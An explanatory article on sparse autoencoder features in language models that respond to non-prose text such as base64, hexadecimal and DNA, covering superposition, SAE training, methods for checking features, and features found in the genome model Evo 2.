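# Features for code, markup, base64 and other non-prose text in language models

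## What is a feature, and what would make it a human concept?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what text comes next. Training adjusts its weights on a very large collection of documents until it predicts well. A good part of that collection is non-prose text, such as program code, web pages with their HTML tags, reference lists, software licences, chat logs, DNA sequences written as letters, and files in base64, which encodes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Since 2023, researchers have found directions inside these models, called features, that respond to each of these kinds of text.

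It is less clear what the features represent. They may match concepts that programmers already have words for, such as a function call or a syntax error. Or they may track regularities of spelling and layout that help the model predict text but that nobody has needed to name. Many of the tools for telling these apart come from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

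### Tokens, activations and neurons

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, symbols or single bytes. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the word "Pattern" after a space becomes the tokens " P" and "attern", and the Arabic letter ث becomes two tokens, one for each of its bytes. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron in the layer. A layer of 512 neurons therefore describes a token by 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space.

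Interpreting such a layer one neuron at a time mostly fails. One neuron in the 2023 model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page), and no sensible description covers all four. Most neurons in the model are like this, and researchers call them polysemantic.

One explanation is superposition. Text has far more properties worth tracking than the network has neurons, so the network represents each property with its own mixture of neurons, which is a direction in activation space. In a space of 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some of the directions in any larger set must overlap a little, and the properties they represent interfere with one another. The interference is tolerable because few properties are present at once. For example, a token is seldom part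 of both a Korean sentence and an HTTP request.

Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons mix unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which neurons typically fired one at a time, which removes superposition, and the neurons still mixed unrelated things. A simple case shows why. One neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each have their own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both, because its loss is lower.

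### The sparse autoencoder

If the meaningful units are directions, somebody has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network with a single hidden layer, which learns to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few active features from a large set. The set of features that one SAE learns is its dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the SAE approximates the activation vector **x** of a token as

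$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, a vector of length one, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the strength of that feature on this token, and **b** is a constant offset, the bias. An encoder computes the strengths:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

*W*ₑ and **b**ₑ are weights that the SAE learns. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Training then minimises, on average over the data,

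$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Without it, the problem would have no useful answer, because with more features than neurons there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same vector. The penalty selects the ways that use few features, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer features.

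These formulas don't refer to meaning, so the SAE isn't trained to detect Korean or HTML in particular. It returns a list of numbered directions. A person, or more often now another language model, then reads the texts on which each direction is active and proposes a label.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) developed nearly the same method in parallel, on small open models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* strongest features on each token, and *ESSI* (2026) lists JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs as other common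 variants.

Later results have made SAEs look less promising. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 text-classification tasks, and Wu and colleagues tested them on 500 concepts. In both evaluations, simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting a concept chosen in advance, and Wu and colleagues found that prompting also beat them at making a model write about one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave SAEs lower priority. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) accepts those results but argues that they concern concepts a researcher already had in mind, and that SAEs remain strong at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Researchers largely discovered features for encoded data and markup that way.

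### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues chose about the smallest language model that is still hard to understand. Its single layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a block of 512 neurons. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens, then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons. They also trained a second copy of the model from a different random initialization to see whether the same features would appear in both.

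In a feature label such as A/1/2357, "A" is the main model (the twin is "B"), "1" is the SAE training run, and 2357 is the feature's number in that run's dictionary. Run A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384, and the largest dictionaries have 131,072. Dictionary size matters because a broad feature in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrow features in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting.

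Most of the detailed work concerns A/1. Of its 4,096 features, 168 never fired on 100 million test examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million; the researchers set both groups aside. When they replaced the activations of the 512 neurons with A/1's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that those neurons provide. With one of the dictionaries of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. A blinded annotator also scored features and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis about what he was scoring. However, he was one of the study's authors, and he scored only 162 features and neurons in total.

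In a one-layer model, each feature acts almost directly on the prediction, so its effect is easy to compute. But such a model is very weak, and what is true of it may not be true of larger models.

Its training text was the Pile, a public collection that the research group EleutherAI assembled. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists the share of bytes in each of the collection's 22 components. The table adds up these shares by kind of text.

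| Kind of text | Components | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pile-CC 18.11%, OpenWebText2 10.01% | 28.12% |
| Scientific and academic writing | PubMed Central 14.40%, preprints in LaTeX 8.96%, PubMed abstracts 3.07%, philosophy papers 0.38%, grant abstracts 0.30% | 27.11% |
| Books | Books3 12.07%, Project Gutenberg 2.17%, BookCorpus2 0.75% | 14.99% |
| Code, questions and answers | GitHub 7.59%, Stack Exchange 5.13% | 12.72% |
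| Court opinions and patents | FreeLaw 6.12%, US patent backgrounds 3.65% | 9.77% |
| Chat logs, forum comments, email | Ubuntu IRC 0.88%, Hacker News 0.62%, Enron emails 0.14% | 1.64% |
| Other | Film and video subtitles 2.15%, Wikipedia 1.53%, mathematics problems 1.24%, European Parliament proceedings 0.73% | 5.65% |

The Pile is an unusual mix of text. More than a quarter of it is academic, partly by design: GitHub takes up slightly more disk space than PubMed Central, but the training mix includes PubMed Central twice and GitHub once. The preprints are LaTeX source, so their mathematics appears as markup. A program extracted the text from the web pages, so much of the HTML in the Pile is probably in the code and the programming questions. The chat logs make up less than one per cent, but they all come from channels about Ubuntu Linux and have a rigid layout, which makes them the sort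 of text a small model can learn well.

### How to check what a feature does

A feature's label is a guess until someone tests it against either the text that activates the feature or the feature's effect on the model's output.

Specificity and sensitivity measure how well a feature matches a property of the text. Specificity is how often the property is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the property is present. A feature for Arabic script, A/1/3450, is highly specific, at least when it activates strongly, but less sensitive. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. In a set of random examples, the feature missed five cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite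 article, and another Arabic feature was active in those places instead.

Such numbers require an independent way to decide whether the property is present. Bricken and colleagues used a formula they call a proxy, log(*P*(*s* | context) / *P*(*s*)), which estimates how much more likely a string *s* is in the supposed context than in the data overall. This works where a known set of characters defines the context. It fails for a topic such as neuroscience, so when Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each activating text from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the label).

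They found sensitivity harder to measure and mostly left it to others. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated it in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by showing a language model a feature's activating texts, asking for ten new texts of the same kind, and counting how many activated the feature. They used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges could not tell 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual activating texts, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. About 6% of these apparently clear features therefore cover only part of what they seem to cover. The study had already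 filtered out rare features and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the surrounding text, so we can infer little from this figure about the harder cases. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with larger dictionaries.

The quickest way to check a feature's effect on the output is to compute its logit weights. Before a model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights shows how much the feature raises or lowers each token's logit. For the Arabic feature, the tokens with raised logits are mostly Arabic characters and pieces of them. The calculation can mislead, for example if the feature only fires where something else has already made those tokens very unlikely.

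Ablation tests how a feature affects the model's predictions on real text. The researcher subtracts *f*ᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ from the activations, which sets the feature to zero, and lets the model finish its prediction. When Cunningham and colleagues did this to a feature that fires on apostrophes, the prediction that fell most was "s", as expected for possessives and "let's".

Steering forces a feature to a chosen value, often far above any it reaches by itself. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Such demonstrations should be treated with care. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They reproduced basic steering, but the result depended on the layer, the steering strength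 and the context, and they had trouble telling features on similar themes apart.

A match between the text that activates a feature and the output it promotes is stronger evidence than either alone. The SAE learns only from the activations, not from how the model uses them later. So if a feature that fires on Arabic text also makes Arabic output more likely, the SAE's training did not create that match.

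### Four tests for a human concept

A feature can pass all of these checks and still correspond to nothing that people think about. Peng and colleagues define a feature as a number that the network computes, a concept as a quality that a text may or may not have, and an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence of a single concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility that some features match whole propositions, or attitudes such as goals, rather than concepts, and recommends "feature" as the neutral word.

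Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes concepts by what they do and sets aside the philosophical dispute over what they are. On this account, a concept sorts things into those it applies to and those it does not, and having it enables a person to perform certain tasks. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. A part of a model represents the concept if that part is active on instances of it, and if removing or changing the part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Ronge and colleagues adopt these two conditions for SAE features.

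One person is a low bar for this purpose. A researcher who studies an odd feature for an afternoon, coins a name for it and explains it to a colleague has met it, and then every feature that anyone manages to describe becomes a human concept. It is better to ask for a word that some community already had for its own reasons. Freiesleben's conditions, tightened in this way and spelled out for text, give four tests:

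1. Some community has a word for it.
2. The feature picks out the same cases as that word.
3. It generalises across surface forms.
4. Its effect on the output fits the meaning of the word.

Freiesleben's example of a concept, the metro, illustrates these criteria. Suppose that an SAE returns a feature that is active on the word "metro" in articles about Paris. Passengers and city planners use the word, so there is a human concept the feature might match. To pick out the same cases as that concept, the feature must also be active on texts about the metros of Munich and London, and inactive on "metronome" and on the newspaper called *Metro*. To generalise across surface forms, it must respond to "subway", "the Tube" and "U-Bahn", and ideally to a description of trains running under a city that uses none of these words. If someone forces the feature to a high value, the model should write about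 lines, stations and tickets. If the model merely repeats the letters m-e-t-r-o, the feature represents the spelling rather than the concept.

A feature may match a word only partly. Freiesleben makes a similar point about a child who adds positive numbers correctly but makes mistakes with negative ones, and so has partly learned addition. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs, so one can measure the match by comparing the inputs that activate a feature with the inputs that a word covers. The feature has low specificity if it is active on many inputs outside the word's set, and low sensitivity if it is inactive on many inputs within it.

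Of the four requirements, the need for an existing word is the easiest to dispute. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and proposes coining new words for the machines' concepts. On that view, a feature without a name may be a good concept that people have yet to learn. This seems right, but the test is whether people already have the concept, not whether they could learn it.

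Requiring a feature to generalise across surface forms raises a different problem for code and markup, because people have many words for surface forms themselves, such as "semicolon", "indentation", "capital letter" and "italics". The requirement is meant to separate human concepts from format detectors, which are features that track the surface form of text and not what the text means or does. But a feature that fires on every semicolon and on nothing else would be a format detector and would also match a human word exactly. To apply the test to such a word, we first have to say which differences in form the word ignores.

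## What do base64 features detect?

Base64 is a useful first case because a programmer can recognise it by its long runs of mixed letters and digits but needs a decoder to learn what it contains. Most of the base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model track only the look of such strings, as one would expect in a small model. One feature, though, seems to detect strings that encode text.

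### How base64 works

Computers store data as bytes, and a byte is eight bits, each a zero or a one. Some channels, such as email and the source of a web page, reliably carry only ordinary characters. Base64 rewrites arbitrary bytes so they can pass through such a channel, using 64 safe characters: the capital letters (values 0 to 25), the lowercase letters (26 to 51), the digits (52 to 61), the plus sign (62) and the slash (63).

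The encoder takes three bytes at a time, which makes 24 bits, and cuts them into four groups of six. Six bits can take 2⁶ = 64 values, so each group becomes one character. A space, for instance, is the byte 32, or 00100000 in binary. Three spaces in a row give this:

| Six bits | 001000 | 000010 | 000000 | 100000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Character | I | C | A | g |

In base64, three spaces become ICAg, and six become ICAgICAg. A decoder has to start at the right character, because if it starts one character late, it reads CAgI and gets three backspaces.

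Much base64 is close to unpredictable. Compressed images and cryptographic keys look like random bits, so when they are encoded in base64, nobody can guess the next character correctly more than about one time in 64. A language model still predicts much better if it detects that the text is base64, since otherwise it would put most of its probability on words and almost none on fragments such as "zf". thebasepoint (2023), the account of one of the study's co-authors, gives the everyday example of "dQw4w9WgXcQ", the string that identifies a video in a web address. The one-layer model could recognise such strings and try to produce more of them.

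### From one feature to three

The smallest dictionary has 512 features, and only one of them, A/0/45, is specific to base64. It seems to be active on every token of a base64 string, and it raises the scores of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which are plausible continuations. These tokens activate the feature again when they appear, so a model that has begun to write base64 tends to keep writing it.

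The dictionary of 4,096 features has three base64 features where the smaller one has A/0/45:

- A/1/2357 is active mainly on letters.
- A/1/2364 is active mainly on digits.
- A/1/1544 is active on some base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious rule.

Together the three features seem to cover the same tokens as A/0/45, and all of them predict fragments such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". With 16,384 features in total, "many more" are specific to base64, but Bricken and colleagues do not describe them individually.

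The three base64 features in A/1 respond to different cases, although having three features for one kind of text at first seemed wasteful and looked like a fault in the method. Their directions are similar, as one would expect of features with similar effects on the output. The SAE can still distinguish them because a feature's encoder weights need not match its direction. The encoder weights of the three features are also similar, but they point further apart than the directions do, which helps the SAE respond to the differences between the three cases.

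The wider dispute about feature splitting includes whether the model itself contains one base64 direction, three, or many. The digit feature and the initially unexplained A/1/1544 are easier to interpret, because each turned out to follow a regularity in the text.

### Why a digit predicts a letter

The digit feature exists because of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokenizer here uses byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging a very common pair of adjacent tokens in a sample of text into a new token. Pairs of digits are common in ordinary text, so "89" has its own token.

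If a base64 string contains the characters Bq89mp, the tokenizer splits them into "Bq", "89" and "mp". It never produces "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp", because it merges the two digits. A lone "8" token is therefore never followed by "9" or any other single-digit token, and the model can use this to predict the next token even if the characters in the string are perfectly random.

The logit weights match this explanation closely. The digit feature and the letter feature raise and lower nearly the same tokens by nearly the same amounts. thebasepoint counts ten exceptions, the digits 0 to 9, and the digit feature gives each of them a lower score than the letter feature does. As with the Arabic feature, the SAE's training cannot have created this match.

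If the string is random and a lone digit rules out all ten digits as the next character, the feature lets the model divide its probability among 54 characters instead of 64. This lowers its loss on that prediction by log₂(64/54), or about a quarter of a bit. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the tokenizer may have merged the next digit with the letter after it, and a token such as "9x" can still follow. But training favors even a small reduction if it comes up often enough.

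The regularity comes from the tokenizer, since base64 itself allows two digits in a row. The feature would not help someone reading the string one character at a time, or a model whose tokenizer gives every digit its own token, as the tokenizers of Google's Gemma models do.

### The feature for encoded text

A/1/1544 took longer to explain. The first clue was that it activated strongly on the token ICAgICAg, which is six spaces in base64. Brian Chen, who co-wrote the study, noticed this and ran the examples on which the feature was active through a base64 decoder. According to thebasepoint, all of them decoded cleanly into readable text, usually program code.

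Bricken and colleagues then searched the examples that most strongly activate each of the three features for stretches that decode to ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation. They found such stretches in the top examples for A/1/1544, but in none of the top examples for the letter and digit features. They concluded that A/1/1544 responds to base64 strings that encode ASCII text.

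An example may begin in the middle of a group of four characters, so the researchers chose the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. This choice can make random data look like text, but it rarely does. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters. Twelve random base64 characters decode to nine random bytes, and the chance that all nine are printable is (95/256)⁹, or about 1 in 7,500. Four possible starting points raise the chance to only about 1 in 1,900, so luck does not explain a whole set of examples that decode cleanly.

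#### What the model gains

It remains to explain why a model would keep track of this. ASCII uses only the numbers 0 to 127, so the first of the eight bits in every ASCII byte is zero. If we write the free bits of three ASCII bytes as *a*, *b* and *c*, the bytes are 0aaaaaaa, 0bbbbbbb and 0ccccccc. Base64 cuts them up as follows:

| Position in the group | Six bits | Possible values | Characters that can appear |
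|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0aaaaa | 32 | A–Z, a–f |
| Second | aa0bbb | 32 | A–H, Q–X, g–n, w–z, 0–3 |
| Third | bbbb0c | 32 | A, B, E, F, I, J and so on: two characters, then a gap of two |
| Fourth | cccccc | 64 | All |

Three of every four characters therefore have 32 possible values instead of 64, so a group of four carries 5 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 21 bits, compared with 24 for random data. The encoding of "the" is dGhl, and each of its letters is in the permitted set for its position. A PNG image starts with the byte 137, whose first bit is a one, so its base64 starts with a lowercase i, which cannot start a group that encodes ASCII.

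To save all three bits, the model has to track which of the four positions comes next. That is hard for a one-layer model, because base64 tokens differ in length and it would have to count characters across them. If the free bits are random, the model can still save about 0.6 bits per group without counting, by using only each character's average frequency over the four positions. For example, the letter A can appear at all four positions, with probability 1/32 at each of the first three and 1/64 at the last. The slash can appear only at the last, with probability 1/64, so A is seven times as common on average.

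The saving is larger for real text, because the free bits are far from random. Indented code contains long runs of spaces, which become repeated ICAg, and a model can predict most of that. Such runs are probably common, since ICAgICAg is a single token and a tokenizer makes an eight-character token only from a sequence that appears often in its sample.

The feature tracks whether a string encodes text, but the model can plausibly detect this from the same character frequencies, without decoding the string. A string with many capital A's and few slashes probably encodes text, while one in which every character is equally common probably doesn't. The study gives no evidence that the one-layer model recovers the hidden words.

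#### What the decoding test leaves open

The evidence for this label is weaker than for the digit feature. The published comparison covers only the strongest examples, and Bricken and colleagues don't report how often encoded text fails to activate A/1/1544. If most of the strongest examples are indented code, the feature might respond mainly to encoded spaces, and the decoder would give the same clean results. One could test this by encoding text with almost no spaces, such as a long list of names separated by commas, and checking whether the feature still activates.

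Still, the result is striking for a model with 512 neurons, and a researcher starting from a list of concepts to test would probably not have thought to include base64 that decodes to text.

### How well the base64 label fits

Bricken and colleagues ran their most detailed checks on the letter feature, A/1/2357. They detected base64 automatically with the same kind of proxy they used for Arabic script, which compares a string's probability in base64 with its probability in the data overall. They calculated the first probability by treating base64 as a random string, in which each of the 64 characters has probability 1/64 and any other character has probability 10⁻¹⁰. They calculated the second by multiplying the ordinary frequencies of the string's tokens. A token's score on this proxy is the highest score of any string that ends with it.

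In an invented example, "zf" makes up one token in a million in ordinary text and "the" makes up one in 50. Under the base64 assumption, "zf" has probability 1/64², or 1 in 4,096, so its score is the natural logarithm of 1,000,000/4,096, or about 5.5. The word "the" has probability 1/64³, or about 1 in 262,000, so its score is about −8.6. Strings therefore pass the test if they use only base64 characters and are rare in ordinary text.

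The correlation between this test and the activity of A/1/2357 is only 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the Arabic feature and 0.55 for a Hebrew feature, each with its own test. Bricken and colleagues think the figure is low mostly because the test is too broad. Their example is hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and A–F. All sixteen characters are also in the base64 alphabet, and long hexadecimal strings are rare in ordinary text, so they pass the test. The model has a separate feature for them, A/1/3817.

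This explanation is plausible, but lone digits also lower the correlation, even where there is no hexadecimal. The test counts them as base64, and A/1/2364 fires on them instead of the letter feature. Two simple checks would separate the causes, but the study reports neither. One is to remove the hexadecimal strings and recompute the correlation. The other is to compute it for A/0/45, which has no separate digit feature alongside it.

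A broad test can also make a feature look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues call A/1/2357 quite specific to base64, partly because the test accepts most of the tokens on which it is active. But the test would also have accepted those tokens if they had been hexadecimal. The claim of specificity therefore rests more on the random examples that the researchers read at each level of activation. There is no percentage for base64 comparable to the 81% for Arabic.

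The feature's effect on the output is clearer. Its logit weights form two groups, a large one around zero and a smaller one of tokens typical of base64. The boundary between the groups is less sharp than for Arabic. Arabic characters almost never appear in English text, but "fr" is both a common abbreviation for French and a possible piece of base64, so there is less reason to raise its logit strongly. Setting the feature to zero makes the expected tokens less likely, and forcing it to a high value makes the model produce them.

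The most similar feature in the second copy of the model is B/1/2165, with a correlation of 0.85. This is a better match than the median for features in A/1, which is 0.72. The match shows that the feature isn't an accident of one initialization, but it's little evidence about other kinds of model because both copies have the same design, training data and tokenizer.

The closest single neuron to the base64 feature A/1/2357 has a correlation of only 0.18 with it. That neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The tokens whose likelihood it raises most are things like filename endings. A researcher who examined the layer neuron by neuron would probably have missed this feature.

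### Base64 neurons before the SAE

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had already trained another single-layer model with a neuron that appeared to respond to base64. The model used SoLU, an activation function that encourages each neuron to respond to one thing. The neuron made the model more likely to predict mixed-case fragments that seldom occur in words, and less likely to predict common English words.

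Bricken and colleagues list three neurons from the SoLU models that resemble features in their smallest dictionary: one for base64 (A/0/45), one for hexadecimal (A/0/119) and one for text in capitals (A/0/317). Nobody used an SAE to find these neurons, so a base64 feature is not just something that SAEs produce. The SoLU models also differed somewhat in design and training data from the model used to train the dictionary. By 2023 the team used the base64 feature as a quick check on new dictionaries, because if it was missing, something had probably gone wrong in training.

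Hexadecimal also provides an early example of splitting. In larger SoLU models, the single hexadecimal neuron seemed to be replaced by several neurons, each for a particular character, such as "3" in hexadecimal. This splitting came with a larger model rather than a larger dictionary. The evidence was informal, because the researchers mostly read the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. They later became more doubtful that such texts show what a neuron does when it activates more weakly.

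### Later and larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 investigation on a large model, although the SAEs needed for it exist. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) followed in December 2025 with SAEs for Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* provides 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each, but no published description of a base64 feature in them has turned up. Most of the available information about base64 features in large models comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that displays the features of many SAEs with labels written by language models.

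Hexadecimal features are the easiest to interpret. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, Neuronpedia lists a feature that labels from three models connect with hexadecimal. One label describes long identifiers such as commit hashes, which name saved versions of a program. The feature is active on roughly 125 of about three million tokens sampled from the Pile (0.004%). The tokens it promotes most strongly are mostly single digits (8, 7, 3, 9, 1, 6 and 0), whereas the digit feature from 2023 suppressed digits. This difference fits the tokenizer explanation, because in Gemma a digit token can follow another digit token. The evidence is weak, however, since one feature is for hexadecimal and the other for base64. Layer 22 of the same model has a similar feature, which Neuronpedia labels as hexadecimal strings, hashes and identifiers.

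The logit weights of base64 features support their labels less than one might expect. A feature in layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B has the label "Base64 encoded strings", but according to Neuronpedia, the tokens it raises most include the Italian word for June and a French participle. The label may still be correct, because multiplying the feature's direction by the output weights skips the many later layers that transform what layer 16 contributes.

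Layer 31 of the same model has a feature labeled "base64 and hex strings". On the same sample of chat conversations, Neuronpedia lists it as active on 0.069% of tokens (about 84,000), against 0.001% (about 1,200) for the layer 16 feature. The broader layer 31 feature comes from a dictionary of about 65,000 features and the narrower layer 16 feature from one of about 262,000, so the pair resembles the split of 2023, when a larger dictionary also gave narrower features. But the two dictionaries belong to different layers, which may represent different things. The layer 31 feature is active on one chat token in every 1,450, so it may also respond to much besides encoded data.

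The label "base64 encoding" may be misleading for a feature in layer 34 of Gemma 2 27B. A feature for base64 strings should raise fragments like "zf", but Neuronpedia lists "Sixty", "encoder", "encoded", "encode" and the digit 6 among the tokens that this one raises most. Those tokens would make more sense in a discussion of encoding, or just after "base" when 64 is about to follow. The feature may therefore respond to the name of the encoding rather than to base64 strings. If so, it would be more like a feature for a programming term than like the base64 features in the 2023 model, and the label doesn't show the difference.

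Different labelling models also give the same feature different labels. Neuronpedia shows two labels for a feature in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from an SAE trained by Andy Arditi. One describes sequences typical of base64 data, especially repeated tokens of two capitals or digits, and the other is "MI". It also shows two for a second Llama feature, one for "code fragments" and one for the parts of hexadecimal numbers written in the style of 0xNN. The logit weights don't show which label is better, since all the listed values for both features are within 0.07 of zero. A feature for the token "MI" and a feature for base64 could look alike in a handful of examples, because "MI" is a likely piece of a base64 string. To tell them apart, one would have to test the feature on base64 strings without "MI" and on ordinary text with it.

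## What do features for DNA, citations and licence text detect?

DNA sequences, journal references and software licences look unlike prose, but some are far easier to predict than others. Nobody can predict the next letter of a DNA sequence much better than chance, while a standard licence repeats the same words in file after file. The 2023 one-layer model has a single broad feature for DNA and a series of very narrow ones for a phrase used in licences.

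### A feature for strings of A, T, C and G

DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical units, called bases or nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, T, C and G. The feature A/1/2937 is active on long strings of these capital letters. It raises the scores of tokens such as AGT and GCC, which are plausible continuations. The same dictionary has three features for base64 but only this one for DNA.

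Bricken and colleagues checked the feature with the same kind of likelihood test as for base64, giving each of the four DNA letters probability 1/4. Because CAT alone may refer to the animal, the test always considers at least two tokens together. Its yes-or-no result has a correlation of 0.8 with the feature's activity, higher than for Arabic, Hebrew and base64. The closest feature in the second copy of the model, B/1/3680, has a correlation of 0.92 with A/1/2937 and also promotes DNA tokens. No single neuron detects DNA as specifically, since DNA makes up only a very small part of the text that activates the most similar neuron.

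Cases where the feature and the test disagree explain much of the gap between 0.8 and 1. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, but at lower levels the feature was often active on text that failed the test. The researchers read a sample of the disagreements and judged that the feature was right and the test too strict in all but two. For example, the test rejects DNA written in groups of three, as in TGG AGT, because a space is not one of the four letters. It also rejects sequences with punctuation or missing bases.

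Another disagreement involves the prefix 5'-. Biologists call the two ends of a DNA strand 5' and 3' and usually write a sequence from the 5' end, as in 5'-TCT. The feature is active on the characters '- before any DNA has appeared. Setting it to zero makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, so the early activation is useful. A detector of the four DNA letters would not activate this early, so the feature is better described as predicting that DNA comes next.

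The feature may also be inactive on the first few tokens of a DNA sequence. In the sampled case where the test detected DNA but the feature was inactive, the feature became active on the next token.

### Why the DNA feature needs no biology

If a model gives the correct token probability *p*, its loss on that token is log₂(1/*p*) bits. Suppose that AGT makes up one token in a million in ordinary text. A model that has not recognised the context as DNA gives AGT roughly that probability, so its loss on those three letters is about 20 bits.

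Now suppose the model recognises DNA but has learned only that it uses four letters. It gives each letter probability 1/4, so its loss is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per letter, or 6 bits for AGT. If the letters are random, no model can achieve a lower average loss.

In this example, recognising the format saves 14 of the 20 bits. Knowledge of biology could reduce only the remaining 6, and only slightly, because most DNA looks nearly random from one letter to the next. A model with 512 neurons would therefore gain more by using them for other features.

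Detecting the format of DNA sequences would be enough to explain everything Bricken and colleagues report about A/1/2937. Their test uses no biology either, and it still matches the feature well. The response to 5'- does show something more, but about how biologists write DNA rather than what DNA does. Shuffling the letters of a real gene would be a direct check, because it destroys the gene but keeps the format. If the feature stayed equally active, it would not distinguish genes from random letters. Bricken and colleagues don't report this check, or whether the feature responds to lowercase sequences or to RNA, which has U in place of T.

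### Features in models trained on genomes

Recognizing the format doesn't help a model trained only on genomes, since a feature for DNA in general would be active all the time. If the model's vocabulary is the four letters, assigning them equal probability gives a loss of 2 bits per letter, and the model can do better only by finding regularities within DNA.

The best-studied example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and learned from 2.4 trillion letters of DNA, without labels marking where genes begin.

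Genes have a regular structure that such a model can use. The cell reads the coding part of a gene in groups of three letters, called codons, and each codon stands for an amino acid or for the end of the protein. Changing the third letter often leaves the amino acid the same. Brixi and colleagues changed single letters near the beginnings of genes and found that changes within the start codon greatly altered the probability Evo 2 gave to the sequence. After the start codon, the effect on the probability followed a pattern that repeated every three letters, and it was smaller at the third letter of each codon.

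Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, trained SAEs on the model's activations. The main one used layer 26 of 32 and a billion letters, half from organisms whose cells have a nucleus (eukaryotes, such as humans) and half from those without one (prokaryotes, such as bacteria). The researchers then took parts of genomes that biologists had already annotated and looked for features that were more active there than elsewhere. They found these, among others:

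| Feature | Where it is most active |
|---|---|
| f/15680 | Coding regions |
| f/28339 | Introns, the stretches inside a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes a protein |
| f/1050 | The first bases of an exon (a stretch that the cell keeps) after an intron |
| f/25666 | The last base of an exon before an intron |
| f/19746 | Prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterial genome |
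| f/24278 | DNA just after a mutation that shifts the grouping into codons or ends the protein too early |

The last feature comes from a separate SAE trained only on eukaryotic genomes. Other features correspond to parts of proteins, such as the coils called α-helices, although the model's training data contains no protein sequences.

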